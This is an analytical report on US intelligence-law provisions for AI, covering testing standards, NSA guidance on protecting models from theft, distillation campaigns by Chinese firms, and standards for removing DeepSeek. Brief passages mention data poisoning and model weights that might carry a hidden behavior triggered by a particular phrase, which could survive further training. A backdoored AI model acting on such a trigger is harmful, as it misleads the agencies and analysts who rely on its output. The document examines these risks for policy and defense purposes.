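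The section would also have changed the intelligence community's interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. An element considering using a foundation model would have had to request or lawfully gather information about the model's training data. It would also have had to avoid, as far as practicable, public models "found to contain information obtained unlawfully".

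Only the sense of the Committees in the explanatory statement remains. It does not mention collection, which leaves the legal question open. It also limits the advice on unlawful data to information on US persons, so a model trained on stolen foreign medical records would have raised a problem under the Senate text but might not under the statement. Neither version makes clear who must "find" that a model contains such data, so an agency could wait for a court ruling or act on a credible news report.

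### Weaker safeguards or useful flexibility

Toh calls the Act's framework "threadbare" compared with NSM-25. Words such as "safety" and "efficacy" are general and subjective, and an agency could mark them as satisfied without learning much. Toh thinks the framework's results depend on turning these words into concrete specifications, building the specifications into daily work, and rewarding agencies for taking them seriously.

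Replacing NSM-25 has strengthened this criticism, because agencies have lost the more detailed public rules that once accompanied the Act. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, says the new memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption.

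Supporters of flexibility consider delay itself dangerous. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" and that the agency has to move fast. The White House argues that faster adoption is compatible with control, and says its memorandum requires systems in use to be robust, steerable and controllable. Another, practical reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute is that a benchmark can become too easy within a year as models improve, and an official can replace it sooner than Congress can.

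This is a good reason to let an officer choose the tests, but it does not explain the lack of a deadline or the loss of the yearly inventory. An inventory would have shown the committees where agencies were using high-impact AI, and it would not have delayed any deployment. Independent testing would have taken longer, but only for the uses where a mistake could do the most harm. As Toh also recognizes, the enacted text has one advantage over NSM-25 in that it makes AI governance a legal requirement. Only Congress can repeal sections 6602(e) and 6603, whereas a president could replace NSM-25 unilaterally.

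### Published standards and the 2027 bill

No testing standards issued under section 6603 were publicly known as of early December 2026. Standards may exist in classified form, since Congress did not require their publication. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 suggests that elements may still use their own methods. Section 703 would have the community's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer review the testing methods and benchmarks "employed within each element" and ensure that they keep pace with the capabilities and effects of the systems being tested.

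The bill would also bring back parts of what negotiators dropped in 2025. Under section 705, the Director would send Congress a classified report every 180 days on new or high-impact uses of AI that any element was considering for the next year. Each report would describe the tests already done, the tests still needed and whether the community had the resources for them. These reports would in some ways be better than the inventory in section 609, because the committees would hear about a use before it began. But the bill relies on the executive branch's definition of "high-impact". The president replaced NSM-25 about two weeks after the committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026, and a narrower definition in the new policies would also narrow the reports.

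Section 702 would require the Director to review every process in which AI helps inform lethal targeting decisions, and to report on how much autonomy the tools have and whether a person must check their output. Section 706 would require elements to label AI output used in intelligence that informs these decisions with the system's name, its task and a contact for questions. If the hypothetical translation model helped locate a target, everyone who later handled the translation on an intelligence community system would see that AI had produced it.

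Section 711 would bar AI systems found to have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of adults without their consent, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill. Agencies would have to remove such systems from their networks unless they could add safeguards or the provider fixed the problem.

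## Protecting AI from theft and removing DeepSeek

Two sections deal with foreign threats. Under section 6601, the NSA must write guidance on protecting AI from theft, and under section 6604, the Director of National Intelligence must write standards for removing DeepSeek. Congress listed what each document must cover but left most of the hard choices to the officials who write them.

### The guidance that the NSA must write

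Section 6601 gives the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a new task by amending section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which covers the center and its functions. The center promotes the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industry. The agency had renamed it by October 2026, and the NSA's web page about its work, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, now uses "SI" instead of "AI". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the term as President Trump's attempt to rebrand AI. The new name does not affect the NSA director's duty to write the guidance.

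Under the enacted text, as posted by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the director must:

- identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially the security problems peculiar to protecting it from theft or sabotage by hostile states;
- identify the parts of the supply chain, development process or product lifecycle that would help a hostile state advance its own AI, or tamper with AI systems, if it gained access to them;
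- identify strategies for dealing with hostile states' cyber threats, from spotting them to recovering from an attack.

The second task amounts to setting priorities, since a developer can't guard everything equally well. Model weights are an obvious priority, because a thief who copies them gets a trained model without paying for the training. A widely used software library is another, because an attacker who altered it could compromise many developers at once.

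The director may work with other agencies, researchers and companies, and may give them computing resources. Participation is voluntary, and the director could lawfully write the guidance without consulting any developers. That would probably produce poor guidance, since many of the weak points are in the companies' own data centers.

The director must also "publish" the guidance, but can choose which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it, and may share it "at unclassified or classified levels". Sending a classified document to a dozen companies with security clearances could therefore satisfy the requirement.

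Congress set no deadline for the work and did not require a report on it. Section 6601 also does not require private developers to follow the guidance, though an agency could make parts of it binding on a vendor by writing them into a contract.

### The longer House plan

Section 411 of the House bill, available from the U.S. Congress, would have had the same center write an "AI Security Playbook". The plan was much more specific:

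| Subject | House section 411 | Enacted section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Advanced AI that the NSA's director determines would pose a "grave national security threat" if stolen | AI technologies, with particular attention to advanced ones; no definition |
| Possible thieves | Nation-states and "other highly resourced actors" capable of the theft | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Meaning of theft | Any unauthorized acquisition, replication or appropriation, including by insiders or through public interfaces | No definition |
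| Outside experts | The director must engage with leading developers and collaborate with a research center | The director may collaborate |
| Government involvement | The director must study when and how the government would need to take part | No study |
| Reports to the intelligence committees | Progress report within 180 days and final report within one year | None |
| Public version | Required for the final report | Not required |

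The House definition of covered AI gave examples of systems that might pose a grave threat, such as those that match or exceed human experts in biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or self-improvement. An ordinary translation model probably would not have met that definition. Under the enacted text, the director can decide how much attention to give such a model.

The House committee also wanted the NSA to look beyond weights to "core insights" about how developers train and run advanced systems. Research by RAND, a US policy research organization, supports including them. RAND estimates that better algorithms roughly triple effective computing power each year, so stolen insights could save a rival years of work. A developer can keep weights on a few secure servers, but insights are spread across code, documents and employees' heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.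 The enacted text doesn't mention insights, but it is broad enough for the NSA to cover them.

Section 411 also required the NSA to identify any levels of security that would need "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. The NSA then had to analyse how that involvement would work and describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment. The description had to consider, among other things, protection for model weights, background checks and security clearances for staff, network access controls, and defenses against espionage.

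Section 411 called for a study and did not authorize anyone to build the project. It also stated that identifying the security levels would not authorize or require any regulation or enforcement. The study would still have given Congress an official account of what a government-run AI project might look like.

### The Senate's research test bed

Section 607 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill called for a research test bed instead of guidance. The NSA's center would have given academic and private researchers subsidized access to a secure computing environment for studying AI security. Researchers could have examined companies' unreleased or otherwise proprietary models there if the companies agreed.

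The NSA could have restricted researchers' publications only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. Other federal agencies could have used the test bed at cost. The bill also required the NSA to coordinate with the Department of Energy in using equipment from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to computing power. The director could have offered incentives in companies' government contracts to persuade them to provide models.

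The two chambers' plans would have complemented each other, because research in the test bed could have revealed weaknesses for the playbook to address. Under section 6601, the director may provide computing resources that could support some of the same research, but no outside researcher is guaranteed them.

### Whether the shorter version is better

Under the shorter version, the NSA can start with the most urgent threats and update its guidance whenever attackers change their methods, without first deciding which systems match human experts in biology or hacking. The version's broad wording also suits technology that is valuable to a rival but not dangerous in itself.

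There was also a case for dropping the study of a government project, since developers might be reluctant to describe their weaknesses to an agency that was studying how the government could build advanced AI itself. The disclaimer about regulation would have helped only partly, because a later Congress could have used the study to justify new controls.

Some threats may be too great for a company to handle alone, and someone in government has to work out how to respond. The House bill directed the NSA to collaborate with a federally funded research center that had studied how to secure models against nation-states. RAND has done this kind of work, and its 2024 report on protecting weights warned that adequate security would require investment to start right away if AI became much more capable within a few years. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National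 Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that theft of unreleased models is the greater danger to US interests. Public tests of released products would not show how well a company protects such models. The House bill also directed the NSA to visit the places where companies develop AI, which could have helped it assess that protection.

Negotiators could have dropped the government project and kept the two reports, so that the intelligence committees would have received a progress report by 16 June 2026 and a final one by 18 December 2026. They could also have kept the public version and put sensitive details in a classified annex, as the House bill allowed. Many engineers who protect AI systems have no security clearance, so guidance that only cleared staff can read would be of limited use to them.

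### What the NSA has published

The NSA issued several documents in 2026 that cover parts of what section 6601 requires, but it is unclear whether the agency counts any of them as the required guidance. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) summarizes a March document that treats data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services as parts of the AI supply chain. The March document also warns of attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in training data, and it overlaps with the second task in section 6601. An NSA press release (2026) announced guidance in October, written with other agencies, on preparing for and managing AI incidents.

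The closest match on theft is a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, is a common and legitimate technique. But the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of using it on a huge scale to copy American models without permission. According to the advisory, the companies have sent millions of requests since at least late 2024, partly through a gray market of intermediaries that hide where the requests come from.

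The three agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make the copied data less useful, and share information with other companies and cloud providers.

In their advisory, the agencies place DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the details, though it does not refute the general accusation.

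The advisory also shows why the House definitions mattered. Section 411 would clearly have covered distillation by a large company, because it included "other highly resourced actors" and theft through public interfaces, whereas section 6601 covers only "nation-state adversaries". NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but knowing about a company's conduct is different from directing it. The NSA can still publish advice on companies under its other powers, as it did here, but that advice may not count towards section 6601.

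A reorganization at the NSA may also affect the work. The agency is replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for AI and one for cybersecurity, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). When the plan became public in September, it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI security center.

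### Proposals for 2027 on theft

Section 704 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would revive the test bed and add testing of models before companies release them. The NSA would then advise companies on security threats to their models and on how foreign governments might use the models for hacking, weapons or surveillance. Companies would not have to follow the advice.

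The section needs a technical correction because it renumbers section 6504 without accounting for section 6601's changes to it. If Congress enacted it as written, section 6504 would have two paragraphs numbered (4), and the cross-references in the rules on theft guidance would refer to the test bed provision instead.

Section 701 would set up a three-year pilot program in which the NSA shares intelligence about threats with AI developers and the companies that run their infrastructure. The information could cover attempts to copy a model's abilities through distillation. Only companies that serve an intelligence element or the Department of Defense could take part. The program could not set standards or best practices, so the guidance under section 6601 would still be necessary.

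In its report on the bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee says it has "repeatedly heard" of a gap in how the government works with AI companies to counter foreign espionage. The committee directs the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI to develop a joint strategy for briefing companies and researchers and collecting information they volunteer. It thinks faster security clearances, or one-time access to classified information for selected experts, would help considerably.

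### Removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems

DeepSeek's own application stores users' questions on servers in China. An analyst who used it for work could reveal what an agency was investigating, even without entering a secret document.

Section 6604 requires the Director of National Intelligence to develop standards and guidelines that require the removal of DeepSeek from national security systems. The section does not itself ban anything, although its heading contains the word "prohibition". The initial standards were due on 16 February 2026, 60 days after the Act became law. The Director had to consult the heads of the other elements and keep the standards consistent with existing federal rules on information security.

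The standards must cover national security systems run by the elements, by contractors, or by others on an element's behalf. A contractor that analyses intercepted messages for the NSA would have to remove DeepSeek from the system it uses for that work. Section 6604 does not clearly cover the contractor's ordinary office network. Some of the agencies' routine administrative systems, such as payroll, may also fall outside the legal definition of a national security system.

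"Removal" fits installed software better than a website, since an analyst can use a chatbot in a browser without installing anything. But the definition includes successor services as well as applications, so the Director would have good reason to require agencies to block the website too.

The standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and research, and rules for reducing the risk when someone uses an exception. For example, the NSA may need to run DeepSeek on an isolated computer to look for security flaws. The research exception is easy to justify, but the national security exception could be very broad, because almost everything an intelligence agency does has a national security purpose. Congress did not say who approves exceptions or require anyone to count them.

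It is unconfirmed whether the Director met the deadline or has published the standards. The Act does not require publication or a report to Congress, so the Director could have complied without any public sign.

The House version, section 405, was almost identical, with the same deadline and exceptions. It would have added the rule to the National Security Act of 1947, while section 6604 stands on its own, but both forms would be permanent law with equal force. More importantly, the House bill's definition covered a successor application or service only if it was "developed or provided by High Flyer or any successor entity" (High Flyer is the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek). The enacted text covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", whoever makes it.

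The Department of Defense's own DeepSeek ban, section 1532 of the same law, is separate.

### Two hard cases for the definition

DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its main models. An agency could run them on its own server in a classified network, using another company's software, without sending any questions to China. The model might still slant its answers on subjects such as Taiwan, or contain a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase.

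The wording of section 6604 suggests that it does not cover the weights alone. People don't normally call a file of numbers an application, and Congress wrote "models and model weights" in section 6602 when it wanted to include them. The case for coverage is stronger once the agency adds a chat window, because its staff then have a chatbot that does much the same as DeepSeek's own. Letting them use it seems to defeat the purpose of a section headed "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek".

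The Director can resolve the question by explicitly covering weights in the standards or another policy. Until then, an agency that wants to study the model could rely on the research exception. For everyday work, the cautious choice is to use a different model. An agency that uses the model anyway must still follow the intelligence community's AI policies, which section 6603 extends to public models in classified environments.

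Suppose a US company downloads DeepSeek's weights, trains them further on its own data and sells the result to an agency as a programming assistant. The House wording would probably have allowed this, because High Flyer neither developed nor provided the finished assistant. A lawyer could have argued that High Flyer developed most of it, but that argument is weak.

The enacted wording leaves more doubt because it omits the reference to High Flyer. Whether it covers the assistant depends on whether the assistant is a "successor" to DeepSeek. A successor usually replaces something, as the next version of the app would, or the same service under a new owner. An unrelated company's product, sold while DeepSeek is still available, does not fit that meaning well. A broader reading would also be hard to limit, since it might cover a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or even one whose developers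 had used a published DeepSeek method.

Section 6604 therefore probably does not cover the assistant, even though further training may not remove a hidden behavior and the agency may not know where the weights came from. The Director could address this by requiring vendors to name the model they built their product on.

The clear benefit of removing High Flyer from the definition is that the standards would still apply to DeepSeek if its owners moved the service to a new company with no obvious link to the old one.

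Section 612 of the Senate's 2027 bill would keep the current wording on DeepSeek and also cover any "product or service" from Chinese entities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a Treasury list of companies in China's military-industrial complex, or the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. Downloaded weights fit the word "product" more easily than "application", so agencies would probably have to remove weights from a listed company. An assistant sold by an American company would still be hard to describe as a product "from" a Chinese entity.

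The change would cover far more than AI, including network equipment from Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. The bill sets no new date for the Director to revise the standards. It would also require every element to complete a security assessment before buying certain Chinese technology, a rule that now applies only to the FBI.
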